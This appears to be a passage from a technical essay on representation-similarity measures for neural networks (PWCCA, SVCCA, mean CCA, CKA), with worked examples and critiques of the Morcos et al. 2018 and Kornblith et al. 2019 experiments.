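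*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) defines the PWCCA weights differently. It sets the weight of h_i to the sum of the absolute values of h_i over the n inputs, a formula in which the neurons do not appear. If each h_i has length 1 and its values are roughly bell-shaped, this sum is about 0.8 × sqrt(n) for every i, so the weights are nearly equal and the score is close to mean CCA. Anyone comparing PWCCA scores from different papers therefore needs to check which formula each paper uses.

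### What the weights measure

Since h_i has length 1, the inner product h_i^T x_j equals the length of x_j times the correlation between neuron j and h_i. A direction therefore gets more weight if it correlates with many neurons, or with neurons whose activations vary strongly. The length of a centred vector is proportional to its standard deviation, so doubling the size of a pattern doubles its weight.

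Take the example with X = (a, eb) and Y = (0.8a + 0.6c, b), where e is the size of the second neuron. The canonical variables are b, with correlation 1 and projection weight e, and a, with correlation 0.8 and projection weight 1. Therefore

PWCCA = (0.8 + e) / (1 + e)

At e = 1 the score is 0.9, the same as mean CCA. As e shrinks, the score falls smoothly towards 0.8, without the jump that SVCCA's score makes at its threshold. At e = 0.01 the score is 0.802.

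The correction is weaker than it may look. Suppose that X has eleven uncorrelated neurons, one of length 10 and ten of length 1. The other layer also has eleven neurons. One of them follows the large neuron of X exactly, and the other ten are unrelated to anything in X. The canonical correlations are then a single 1 and ten zeros. If the canonical variables line up with the neurons of X, the three ways of averaging give:

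| Weighting | Weight of the shared direction | Total weight of the ten others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (mean CCA) | 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Absolute values (PWCCA) | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Squares | 100 | 10 | 0.91 |

The shared pattern supplies 91 per cent of the layer's variance but receives only half of the weight in PWCCA, because ten weak directions together count as much as one strong direction ten times as large as each of them. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes PWCCA as emphasising the directions that explain the most variance. PWCCA tends to do this, but its weights are not proportional to variance. If both the absolute inner products and the canonical correlations were squared, the score would become the variance explained by linear regression, as Kornblith and colleagues pointed out in 2019.

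PWCCA can be at most 0.50 in this example. The ten zero correlations are equal, so their canonical variables are not unique, and any ten perpendicular directions in the space of the small neurons are equally valid. One such direction is the sum of all ten small neurons, scaled to length 1. Its inner product with each of them is 1/sqrt(10), so its weight is the sum of ten such terms, about 3.2. A direction that coincides with a single neuron has a weight of only 1. For ten randomly oriented directions, the weights add up to about 26 on average, which lowers PWCCA to 10/36, or 0.28.

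Squared weights would give 0.91 in either case, because the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 whatever its orientation. In real data, small chance correlations break the ties, so the directions the software returns for unrelated noise are usually mixtures of many neurons. PWCCA then gives the noise more weight than you would expect from the sizes of the individual neurons.

A feature's size in a layer's representation may not be a good guide to its importance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, discuss a small network trained to classify two features of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear. The network classified both without error on new inputs, using the same kind of linear classification from the same layer. Yet the linear feature accounted for more than 50 per cent of that layer's variance and the nonlinear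 one for about 5 per cent. Much of the difference came from the order of learning, since features that a network learns first tend to take up more of the variance. Training on the nonlinear feature first narrowed the gap.

This evidence counts against the hypothesis behind projection weighting, although Lampinen and colleagues demonstrate the consequences with other methods. In one comparison based on distances between inputs, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports the original experiments. PWCCA should be less affected by this bias than a measure based on variance, because it uses absolute values instead of squares. If each feature occupied one direction, a variance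 ratio of 10 to 1 would become a weight ratio of about 3.2 to 1. This helps when a faint direction matters and hurts when it is noise, and we can't tell which is the case from the activations alone.

### A simulation with known signal and noise

Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial layers with 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs. In the first layer, k neurons carry signal drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the other 200 - k carry weaker noise. The second layer contains the same signal after a random rotation, plus fresh noise. By construction, k directions match perfectly and the rest have nothing in common. They varied k from 20 to 199.

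Morcos, Raghu and Bengio made the noise weaker than the signal because they considered this typical of neural networks. They cite the success of network compression as evidence, since it deletes small connection weights with little loss of accuracy. The parallel is loose because a small connection weight is not the same as a low-variance direction in the activations.

They compared PWCCA only with the plain mean in this test. They reported that the plain mean was extremely sensitive to the ratio of signal to noise dimensions and underestimated the shared structure, while the weighted mean was "largely robust". A NIPS reviewer complained that the submission gave only a rudimentary description of the experiment, and the final paper describes the set-up in an appendix.

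The set-up is simple enough to estimate the scores from the formula. The appendix gives the noise as N(0, 0.1). Reading 0.1 as the standard deviation, each noise neuron is a tenth of the size of a signal neuron. A randomly oriented direction among m uncorrelated neurons of size s has a projection weight proportional to s × sqrt(m), and there are m such directions, so the whole group has a weight proportional to s × m^1.5. The weights of signal and noise are then in the ratio

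k^1.5 : 0.1 × (200 - k)^1.5

For k = 20 this is 89 to 242, so the noise has more than 70 per cent of the weight, although it makes up only 8 per cent of the variance. Including the chance correlations between the two sets of noise, and the small chance overlaps between noise and signal within a layer, gives these approximate scores:

| Signal dimensions out of 200 | Mean CCA | PWCCA | Average with squared weights |
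|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 180 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

PWCCA is clearly better than the plain mean throughout, and "largely robust" is a fair description when at least half of the dimensions carry signal. It is not a fair description at k = 20, although the appendix describes a low-dimensional signal in many dimensions of noise as the case of particular interest. The signal directions all have correlations of 1, so their orientation is arbitrary, but no choice of orientation would raise the PWCCA score at k = 20 much above 0.5. If 0.1 is the variance of the noise instead of its standard deviation, the first three PWCCA scores fall to about 0.36, 0.55 and 0.82.

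SVCCA would behave very differently on these layers. At k = 20 the noise accounts for about 8 per cent of the variance, so a threshold of 99 per cent keeps well over a hundred noise directions, and the score stays close to mean CCA. At k = 120 the noise accounts for less than 1 per cent, so the same threshold removes all of it and the score is close to 1. A lower threshold could also remove the noise at k = 20, but a user would need to know the noise's strength to choose that threshold.

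### Weighting does not lower the chance level

Pasad calls PWCCA a robust form of CCA, and Kornblith and colleagues present it as a way to make CCA less sensitive to perturbations. Both descriptions are accurate for directions that account for little of a layer's activity, but not for the other source of spurious similarity, the high correlations that CCA finds between unrelated layers when there are few inputs. If one layer is Gaussian noise, the expected PWCCA score equals the expected mean CCA.

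To see why, fix X, which may be a trained layer with a few dominant directions, and let Y be Gaussian noise drawn independently for each input. As *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008) explains, the columns of a Gaussian matrix span a subspace that is equally likely to have any orientation. After centring, the same is true within the (n - 1)-dimensional space of centred vectors. *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026) uses the same fact to calculate how much information two unrelated datasets appear to contain about each other.

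The canonical correlations are the diagonal entries of D in the singular value decomposition Q_X^T Q_Y = S D T^T, and h_i = Q_X s_i, where s_i is the i-th column of S. We can rotate the subspace of Y in a way that turns vectors within the space spanned by X and fixes every vector perpendicular to it. The rotated subspace is exactly as probable as the original. The rotation multiplies Q_X^T Q_Y on the left by an orthogonal matrix B, so the decomposition becomes (BS) D T^T. The correlations in D stay the same, but each s_i rotates to B s_i.

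Any B is possible, so for a given set of correlations, all orientations of the s_i are equally likely. The normalised weights alpha_i depend only on X and on the s_i. They are therefore independent of the correlations. By the same symmetry each alpha_i has the same expected value, and since they add up to 1, that value is 1/p. Hence

expected PWCCA = (1/p) × (expected rho_1 + ... + expected rho_p) = expected mean CCA

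This result holds even when variance differs greatly within X. CCA finds the directions that happen to fit the noise in Y, regardless of how strongly X varies along them. A dominant neuron in X contributes to the weights of all the canonical variables, and each is equally likely to receive the largest share. PWCCA therefore has the same chance levels as mean CCA, including the perfect scores that occur when there are too few inputs for the width of the layers.

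Weighting reduces the effect of chance correlations when two layers share strong directions and the unrelated remainder is weak. In the simulation with k = 100, chance correlations between noise directions contribute about 0.10 to the mean CCA of 0.60, but only about 0.02 to the PWCCA of 0.93, because the strong shared directions leave less weight for the noise. Two layers with nothing in common have no shared directions to produce this effect, so the weights don't help a researcher determine whether two layers are related at all.

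### Two trained networks, and the case for truncation

The tutorial in the code repository allows a direct comparison of the measures. It uses two networks, each with three hidden layers of 500 neurons, trained separately on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. It compares their second hidden layers on the 10,000 test images. Two Gaussian noise matrices of the same size provide the chance level.

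| Measure | Trained layers | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.407 | 0.191 |
| Mean of the 20 highest correlations | 0.958 | 0.411 |
| PWCCA | 0.715 | 0.192 |
| SVCCA with 20 dimensions | 0.733 | 0.035 |

Switching from mean CCA to PWCCA raises the score of the trained layers by 0.31 and that of the noise by less than 0.002. This fits the argument above, since the trained layers share mainly their strong directions and PWCCA gives those more weight. Averaging only the 20 highest correlations raises both scores, because it also selects the largest correlations in the noise.

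PWCCA and SVCCA give almost the same score for the trained layers, but their chance levels differ widely. Mean CCA covers 27 per cent of the distance from chance to a perfect score, PWCCA 65 per cent and SVCCA 72 per cent. The tutorial also finds that SVCCA separates the trained layers from noise most clearly in this case.

One NIPS reviewer asked why the change of method was necessary, arguing that if a singular value decomposition has already removed the noise directions from each layer, there may be no need to give uninformative canonical directions less weight. The same reviewer called the new measure the weakest point of the paper, but the authors' reply persuaded them to raise their rating and vote to accept. Another reviewer asked whether SVCCA would have led to the same conclusions. The appendix of the final paper compares the two methods on one of its main experiments, where SVCCA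 shows the same broad pattern but misses some of the detail.

The most practical advantage of PWCCA is that it has no threshold to choose. The tutorial settled on 20 dimensions after inspecting the singular values, and those 20 account for only about half of the values' sum. A different number would have given a different score. Ecco's *Analysis*, the documentation of a software library for studying language models, recommends PWCCA as more convenient because it avoids this choice. The library's SVCCA function keeps 20 dimensions by default, whatever the width of the layer, and the documentation warns that a meaningful score depends on an appropriate value. Pasad likewise chose PWCCA for speech models because it adds no such setting, and noted that researchers have not agreed on a preferred variant of CCA.

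PWCCA avoids the threshold but needs more data. It keeps all 500 dimensions of the MNIST layers, and its chance level falls slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of inputs. Lowering it from 0.192 to 0.035, the chance level of SVCCA with 20 dimensions, would take about 300,000 images, but MNIST has only 70,000.

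## What the 2018 experiments found with the new measure

Morcos and colleagues applied PWCCA to image classifiers and language models. The classifiers had eleven convolutional layers, with 64 filters per layer near the input and 512 near the output, and were trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) on CIFAR-10. Before comparing two layers, the researchers averaged each filter's output over all positions in the image, so each filter counts as one neuron and each image as one input. Averaging discards where in the image a filter responded, but it keeps the matrices narrow. With all 50,000 training images, a layer of 512 neurons has almost 100 inputs per neuron, and the chance level of PWCCA is only about 0.09. The corresponding distance, 1 - PWCCA, is about 0.91.

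### Networks that memorise and networks that generalise

A convolutional network can fit its training images almost perfectly even when their labels are random, but with no rule to learn, it can only memorise each image's label. Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels and five on the same shuffled labels. Within each group, the networks differed only in their random initial weights and the order of the training data. Both groups reached almost zero training loss.

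In the early layers, all pairs of networks were about equally similar, whichever labels they had learned. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network needs edge detectors and similar features for any labelling. In the later layers, the generalising networks were much closer to one another than the memorising networks were, although the distances between them were still well above zero. Two memorising networks that had learned identical labels were as far apart as a memorising network and a generalising one. Google Research's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018) interprets this as a sign that there are many ways to memorise a dataset but fewer to learn a solution that generalises.

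The pattern changed at the softmax layer, which turns the network's output into a probability for each class. On training images, the networks within each group converged to nearly identical outputs because they had fitted the same labels. On test images, only the generalising networks produced similar outputs.

Cosine and Euclidean distance did not detect the difference between the groups in the later layers. Mean CCA and SVCCA did, but mean CCA did not show that the generalising networks become more similar again in the last two layers. Both also gave larger distances than PWCCA in the early layers. Morcos and colleagues call these distances overestimates, although nobody knows the true distance between two trained networks. The lower PWCCA distance means only that the well-matched directions have more than an equal share of the weight. The weighting may not fully explain PWCCA's results,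 because a threshold also removed low-variance noise, according to the caption of the main figure.

A NIPS reviewer asked for a direct test of the suggestion that memorising networks are as diverse as networks trained on different labels. The obvious control would be to train a third group of networks on a second set of random labels. If these networks differed more from the first memorising group than that group's members differ from each other, sharing labels would have made the first group's hidden layers somewhat more similar.

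Later studies confirmed the contrast by comparing networks' outputs instead of their hidden layers. In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) generated images that one network assigned as strongly as possible to a given class, then measured how differently a second network classified them. Networks trained on true labels classified the images almost identically, even when their sizes and designs differed, whereas networks trained on random labels classified them differently even when only their initial weights differed. The differences also grew as the share of random labels increased. Gu and Tresp conclude that there is one way to learn and many ways to memorise. The PWCCA distances do not support the claim of one way to learn for hidden layers, since generalising networks can give the same answers even when their hidden layers differ considerably.

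Attri and Guth (2026) repeated the softmax comparison with 20 smaller networks per condition in *Memorization in image classification*. The networks trained with random labels came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they became more confident and disagreed more. They disagreed even more when random pixels replaced the photographs, so the disagreement does not depend on the structure of natural images.

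As *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes, comparisons between networks offer little insight into any single one.

### Wider networks, and the link with accuracy

For the second experiment, Morcos and colleagues multiplied the number of filters in every layer by one of 13 constants from 0.25 to 7, and trained five networks at each width. The experiment was motivated by the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network succeeds because it is more likely to contain a small subnetwork with lucky initial weights. If so, several large networks might contain the same lucky subnetwork and end up alike.

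The final layer had 128 filters in the narrowest networks and 3,584 in the widest. Comparing whole layers would have favoured the wide networks, because chance similarity rises with width. On 50,000 images, two unrelated layers score about 0.04 if they have 128 neurons each and about 0.23 if they have 3,584. Gröger and colleagues later identified this effect as a confounder in comparisons between models of different sizes. Morcos and colleagues avoided it by drawing 128 random filters from the final layer of every network, which was the whole layer in the narrowest networks but less than 4 per cent of it in the widest.

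Subsampling also introduces a bias, but in the opposite direction. Suppose two of the widest networks had the same 3,584 filters. Two random samples of 128 would share only about four or five filters, so the networks would look less similar than they are unless many filters respond alike. The true effect of width may therefore be larger than measured.

The distance between trained networks fell from about 0.47 at the narrowest width to about 0.28 at the widest. Between untrained networks, it fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63 and levelled off beyond about 1,000 filters. Most of the effect of width therefore appears during training. The untrained networks are also a more demanding baseline than chance, because both networks in a pair were responding to the same images and so were much closer together than unrelated noise would be. Cosine and Euclidean distance did not reveal the effect of width.

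Morcos and colleagues also relate the result to the theory of infinitely wide networks, which treats each neuron in an untrained layer as a random draw from the same distribution of response patterns, a Gaussian process. With enough draws, two whole layers would span the same patterns and the distance between them would go to zero. But two samples of 128 neurons would still differ no matter how wide the networks are, so the theory predicts that the subsampled distance will plateau, as it did for the untrained networks. The theory doesn't explain why the trained networks grew so much closer.

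The wider networks also classified test images more accurately. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between distance and test accuracy was -0.96. Morcos and colleagues suggest that the distance, which can be computed from training images alone, could predict test accuracy without a validation set. A NIPS reviewer objected that width alone could produce the correlation, since it lowers the distance and raises the accuracy.

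A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Networks of three widths have average distances of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.28 and average accuracies of 80, 84 and 87 per cent. At each width, four pairs of networks have distances 0.01 above or below the average and accuracies half a point above or below it, in all four combinations. Distance and accuracy are then uncorrelated among pairs of the same width, but their correlation across all twelve pairs is still -0.98. To show that similarity predicts accuracy, a study would need networks of one width that differ in accuracy, as the reviewer proposed, but the published figure still varies the width.

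*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) joined the lower part of one network to the upper part of another through a trained connecting layer. These combined networks performed better as width increased, in line with the 2018 result. According to the paper, however, similarity scores do not necessarily indicate how well such a combination will perform.

Kornblith and colleagues confirmed the width result in 2019 with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two layers' matrices of similarities between inputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) found the same tendency in very small networks, with layers of 16 to 256 neurons.

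However, more width can also make parts of two networks less alike, at least by CKA. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) used CKA on residual networks and found that, when a network is very large for its training set, many consecutive layers become almost identical to one another. A single high-variance direction dominates these layers, and they differ from one trained network to the next, while the other layers remain similar across networks. CKA's score depends heavily on the dominant direction. PWCCA gives weaker directions more influence, so it might rate the same layers differently.

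### Two hundred networks in five clusters

Morcos and colleagues compared 200 networks of identical design that had learned the true labels with different initial weights and learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. They computed the distance between the eighth layers of all 19,900 pairs of networks. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to their learning rates, and one cluster was very different from the other four. All the networks had similar training loss and many had similar test accuracy, so loss and accuracy alone would not have revealed most of these differences.

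The clusters also matched an earlier result that did not involve CCA. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) had ablated networks, setting more and more filters to zero in random order, and recorded how quickly accuracy on the training images fell. Accuracy fell more slowly in the five networks that generalised best than in the five that generalised worst. When the researchers plotted robustness to ablation against generalisation error for all 200 networks, the networks formed separate groups that matched the PWCCA clusters almost perfectly.

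This agreement makes it unlikely that the clusters are an artefact of PWCCA. It is weaker evidence that training has five natural outcomes, because both analyses used the same networks and the learning rate could affect both measurements. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues varied the learning rate to obtain networks that generalise to different degrees. If they used only a few distinct values, clusters could appear even if the solution changes gradually with the learning rate. Training networks with learning rates spread evenly over the same range would show whether the solutions change abruptly.

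Morcos and colleagues conclude that networks can settle into several kinds of solution, depending largely on the training settings, and they leave open what distinguishes these solutions. Gu and Tresp found one way to learn, but all their networks used the same learning rate, so the two results do not conflict. Morcos and colleagues could also have used the 200 networks to answer the reviewer's question about accuracy at a fixed width, but they do not report whether distance correlated with accuracy in these networks.

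### Language models during training

The remaining experiments used the recurrent language models for Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. These were long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which read a text word by word and carry a vector of activations, the hidden state, from each word to the next. Morcos and colleagues trained them using public code with its standard settings. They now used PWCCA to measure how close each layer was to its final state.

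Layers closer to the input approached their final state earlier on both text collections, and also in a deeper LSTM trained on WikiText-2. For the deeper network, mean CCA gave noticeably different results, which Morcos and colleagues take as evidence that the weighting matters. A clearer pattern is not necessarily more accurate, but cosine and Euclidean distance provide some support for this one because they showed the same bottom-up order, with more noise.

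The order does not hold for every language model. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, trained a two-layer LSTM on 227 million words and symbols from Wikipedia and found that the first layer settled slightly after the second. They suggest this happened because their much larger dataset supplied enough training data within the early epochs.

Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, found the same bottom-up order in Pythia, a family of language models with the more recent Transformer design. They used CKA to compare five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Earlier layers settled faster at every size. In the largest model, nearly all layers resembled their final state within the first 20 per cent of training, while most layers of the 160-million-parameter model remained different from their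 final state for much longer.

Researchers disagree about the cause of this order. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* attributes it to flatter minima in the lower layers, which make their gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, more stable. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists several explanations that partly contradict one another. Lower layers may have reached their best state, they may stop changing because their gradients have become too small, or they may simply stay closer to their initial weights. In the last case, they would resemble their final state early without having learned quickly, and comparing them with that state, using PWCCA or any other measure, would not reveal the difference.

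### Hidden states within a sequence

Morcos and colleagues also compared hidden states at different points in a text while the weights stayed fixed. They began with an artificial recurrent network that only rotates its hidden state at each step. All the states were equivalent under CCA, but not under cosine or Euclidean distance. The result was the same when they added a nonlinear term with a scale factor as high as 100.

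For the trained LSTMs, Morcos and colleagues divided the text into stretches of 20 steps and compared the hidden states at each position with those at the last position. Even with CCA, they found little similarity until late in the stretch. They conclude that the hidden state varies nonlinearly, but new words can lower the correlation even in a linear system. For example, if each step multiplies a single-number hidden state by 0.9 and adds an independent random input, the rule is linear, yet states ten steps apart have a correlation of only 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

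A control experiment separated the two causes by feeding the network the same input for 20 steps. When the repetition began after only a little varied text, the hidden states were highly similar under CCA, so the network behaved almost linearly without new words. When it began after a long varied text, the CCA distance was much larger, so the nonlinearity depends on what the network has already read. Morcos and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary.

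## The 2019 objection: invariance, layer matching and centred kernel alignment

In 2019 Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity measure for neural networks should not be invariant to invertible linear maps, as canonical correlations are. They proved that this invariance makes scores useless for very wide layers, and they devised a test in which PWCCA did no better than guessing. They proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead, and it became widely used.

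### Layers with more neurons than inputs

The theorem concerns any score s(X, Z) that stays the same when an invertible matrix A multiplies X, so that s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z). Let X and Y be two layers of the same width, and suppose that both matrices have rank n, which means that their n rows are linearly independent. This requires at least n neurons. Then

s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z

so the score cannot distinguish X from Y, whatever the two layers compute.

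The proof constructs an invertible A that turns X into Y. If the layers have exactly n neurons, both matrices are square and invertible, and A = X^(-1) Y gives XA = Y. With more neurons, neither matrix has an inverse, so Kornblith and colleagues first add rows to each until it is square, choosing the new rows perpendicular to the existing ones. The enlarged matrices X' and Y' are invertible, so A = X'^(-1) Y' gives X'A = Y', and the first n rows are XA = Y. Hence s(Y, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z). Centring reduces the largest possible rank to n - 1, so the problem begins at n - 1 neurons for centred layers.

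A convolutional layer can easily have more neurons than the training set has images. In one of the networks in the 2019 study, the first layer has 96 filters, each producing 32 × 32 values per image. If every value counts as a neuron, the layer has 98,304 neurons, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural to need more images to compare two networks than to train them.

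The theorem does not strictly apply to PWCCA, since an invertible map of X can change the projection weights, but this makes no difference in practice. Once Y has enough neurons to span the whole space of centred vectors, every rho_i is 1, and so is any weighted average of them. PWCCA therefore gives a perfect score when comparing a trained layer with a wide enough matrix of random numbers.

The theorem does not apply to layers much narrower than the number of inputs, such as those in the standard networks of Morcos and colleagues. Objecting to linear invariance in comparisons like theirs requires a different argument.

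### Why training makes scale matter

Kornblith and colleagues accept that the next layer can undo an invertible map in a trained network, but they object that the same map would have changed how the network learned. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error, and learns from strong patterns faster than from weak ones.

Suppose a linear readout of X = (a, 0.01b) has to learn the target a + b. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.5, each gradient step halves the error along a but removes only one part in 20,000 of the error along b. After ten steps, about 0.1 per cent of the error along a remains, compared with 99.95 per cent of the error along b. Multiplying the second neuron by 100, which is an invertible map, would make both errors shrink equally fast.

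Rotating the neurons does not affect training in this linear case. Networks also usually start from random weights with no preferred direction, so a fixed rotation of their activations does not change which training runs are likely. Kornblith and colleagues therefore want a score to ignore rotations, and also any rescaling that is the same for all neurons. They cannot also make it ignore the rescaling of single neurons. The singular value decomposition splits every invertible matrix into a rotation, a rescaling of single coordinates and another rotation, so a score that ignored both operations would ignore every invertible linear map.

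The scale of activation patterns also tends to be similar across separately trained networks. When Kornblith and colleagues plotted CIFAR-10 images along the two strongest patterns in the same layer of two networks, the plots looked alike. Distances between the activations for different inputs depend mainly on such strong patterns. These distances are useful in style transfer, for example, which repaints one picture in the manner of another. A fully invariant measure gives the same score whether two networks share only their strongest patterns or only their weakest.

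*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports experiments in which linear maps of CIFAR-10 representations changed the cosine similarities between inputs, and even which inputs were nearest neighbours, without changing the network's function. The effect grew with the map's condition number. The function a network computes therefore does not determine the distances between inputs in its representations. Those distances may still be a property of the networks that training usually produces, which is enough for the 2019 argument.

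### Projection weights and linear regression

PWCCA does let scale count, through its projection weights, and Kornblith and colleagues showed how close this brings it to ordinary linear regression. Fit each neuron of X by least squares from the neurons of Y, and let R² be the share of X's total variance that the fits explain. If X is no wider than Y, then

R² = (b_1 rho_1² + ... + b_p rho_p²) / (b_1 + ... + b_p)

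with b_i = (h_i^T x_1)² + ... + (h_i^T x_p1)²

This is PWCCA with both the inner products and the canonical correlations squared.

To derive it, note that X spans a space of p1 dimensions and that the p1 canonical variables h_i are perpendicular vectors of length 1 in that space. They form a basis, so every neuron is a sum

x_j = (h_1^T x_j) h_1 + ... + (h_p^T x_j) h_p

and its squared length is the sum of the squared coefficients. Adding the squared lengths of all the neurons gives b_1 + ... + b_p, which is the total variance of X up to a constant factor.

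The least-squares prediction of h_i from Y is the perpendicular projection of h_i onto the space that Y spans. Since h_i has correlation rho_i with g_i and is uncorrelated with every direction of Y perpendicular to g_i, the prediction is rho_i g_i. The prediction of neuron j is therefore

rho_1 (h_1^T x_j) g_1 + ... + rho_p (h_p^T x_j) g_p

The g_i are also perpendicular and have length 1, so the squared length of this prediction is the sum of the terms rho_i² (h_i^T x_j)². Adding over the neurons gives the explained variance, b_1 rho_1² + ... + b_p rho_p², and dividing by the total gives the formula.

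The condition that X be no wider than Y is necessary. If X is wider, there are only p2 canonical variables, too few to span X. For example, if X = (a, b) and Y contains only the neuron a, the weighted formula gives 1, although Y explains only half of X's variance.

The identity gives PWCCA an approximate meaning. Weighted by X, it indicates how well a linear readout of Y could reproduce the neurons of X. But PWCCA uses absolute values where regression uses squares, and this makes the score depend on how the patterns are distributed over individual neurons. Take two neurons

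x_1 = h_1 + h_2/sqrt(2) and x_2 = h_2/sqrt(2)

and let the other layer contain h_1 exactly but nothing correlated with h_2, so that the canonical correlations are 1 and 0. Rotating the two neurons by 45 degrees produces

x_1' = (x_1 + x_2)/sqrt(2) = h_1/sqrt(2) + h_2

x_2' = (x_2 - x_1)/sqrt(2) = -h_1/sqrt(2)

| | Projection weight of h_1 | Projection weight of h_2 | PWCCA | Score with squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
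| Original neurons | 1 | 1.414 | 0.414 | 0.5 |
| Rotated neurons | 1.414 | 1 | 0.586 | 0.5 |

The rotation raises PWCCA from 0.414 to 0.586, although it leaves the canonical correlations and the distances between inputs unchanged. If the weights are computed with squares instead of absolute values, both directions have weight 1 before and after the rotation.

Rotation usually affects the score less in wide layers. A rotation can change a projection weight by a factor of up to sqrt(p1), about 23 for 512 neurons, but only if the canonical variable correlates with a single neuron before or after the rotation. If every canonical variable correlates with many neurons before and after the rotation, all the projection weights change by similar factors and the score hardly changes.

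Reordering the neurons does not change a sum over them, so PWCCA is invariant to permutations, although Klabunde and colleagues list it as lacking this invariance. When X supplies the weights, PWCCA is also invariant to invertible maps of Y, because the rho_i and the h_i stay the same.

### How CKA weights both layers

CKA starts from the similarities between inputs. In the linear version, the first layer gives the n × n matrix K = XX^T, in which the entry K_ik is the inner product of the activations for inputs i and k. The second layer gives L = YY^T. If the same pairs of images produce similar activations in both networks, the two matrices resemble each other. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between them when each is written out as a list of n² numbers:

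CKA = (sum over i, k of K_ik L_ik) / ( |K| |L| ) = |Y^T X|² / ( |X^T X| |Y^T Y| )

Here |M|² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M. The second form needs only inner products between neurons, not a matrix inverse or decomposition. Rotating X leaves XX^T unchanged, so CKA is invariant to rotations. A variant with a radial basis function (RBF) replaces each inner product in XX^T with a quantity that falls as the distance between the two inputs grows.

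To compare CKA with canonical correlations, let u_1, u_2, ... be the singular patterns of X, with squared singular values lambda_1, lambda_2, ..., and let v_j and mu_j be the same for Y. Then

mean squared CCA = (sum over i, j of (u_i^T v_j)²) / p1

CKA = (sum over i, j of lambda_i mu_j (u_i^T v_j)²) / ( sqrt(lambda_1² + lambda_2² + ...) × sqrt(mu_1² + mu_2² + ...) )

Both formulas add up the same squared overlaps between patterns. CKA multiplies each squared overlap by the variance of the pattern in X and the variance of the pattern in Y, so swapping X and Y doesn't change the score.

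CKA's weighting is also much steeper than PWCCA's. In the earlier example, a layer with one neuron of length 10 and ten of length 1 is compared with a layer that shares only the large neuron. If the second layer's neurons have the same lengths, CKA is 0.999. Regression gives 0.91 and PWCCA at most 0.50.

For the smaller example, with X = (a, eb) and Y = (0.8a + 0.6c, b), the measures give:

| Measure | e = 1 | e = 0.01 |
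|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| PWCCA, weighted by X | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| R² of X predicted from Y | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Linear CKA | 0.82 | 0.45 |

When b is faint in X, regression gives 0.64, the square of the 0.8 correlation for a. CKA divides this by sqrt(2) because Y has two equally strong patterns while X has practically one. Unlike regression and PWCCA weighted by X, CKA therefore penalises a difference in how variance is distributed.

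### Finding the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues proposed what they call a sanity check. If two networks have the same design but were trained from different initial weights, each layer of the first should score highest with the layer in the same position in the second. They trained ten 10-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and recorded how often the corresponding layer scored highest under each measure. For the asymmetric measures, PWCCA and regression, they added the scores from the two directions.

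Kornblith and colleagues also tried the test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, which alternate between self-attention, which combines information across words, and a feed-forward network that processes each word separately. They ran 75,804 word tokens through the encoders and recorded the activations at four points within each sublayer, which gives four accuracies per measure.

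| Measure | Convolutional networks (% correct) | Transformers (% correct, lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3 to 94.9 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 87.8 to 95.3 |
| SVCCA | 9.9 | 75.9 to 89.5 |
| SVCCA with squared correlations | 15.1 | 84.7 to 90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 to 96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 to 83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 to 95.6 |
| RBF CKA, medium bandwidth | 99.1 | 89.1 to 98.1 |

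In the convolutional networks, linear CKA almost always matched layers correctly. PWCCA did so 11.1 per cent of the time, the same rate as random guessing among the nine candidate layers. The test left out the final layer, which produces the class scores. Other thresholds for SVCCA did not help.

Differences in width probably account for part of this failure. The first two layers of these networks each have 16 filters with 32 × 32 positions, or 16,384 neurons if each position counts as a neuron. The last two convolutional layers each have 2,304. On 50,000 images, a layer of 2,304 neurons has an expected mean squared CCA of 0.33 with an unrelated layer of 16,384 neurons, but only 0.05 with an unrelated layer of its own width. Measures based on canonical correlations therefore give higher scores to the widest layers regardless of what they contain, which would explain why mean CCA did worse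 than guessing.

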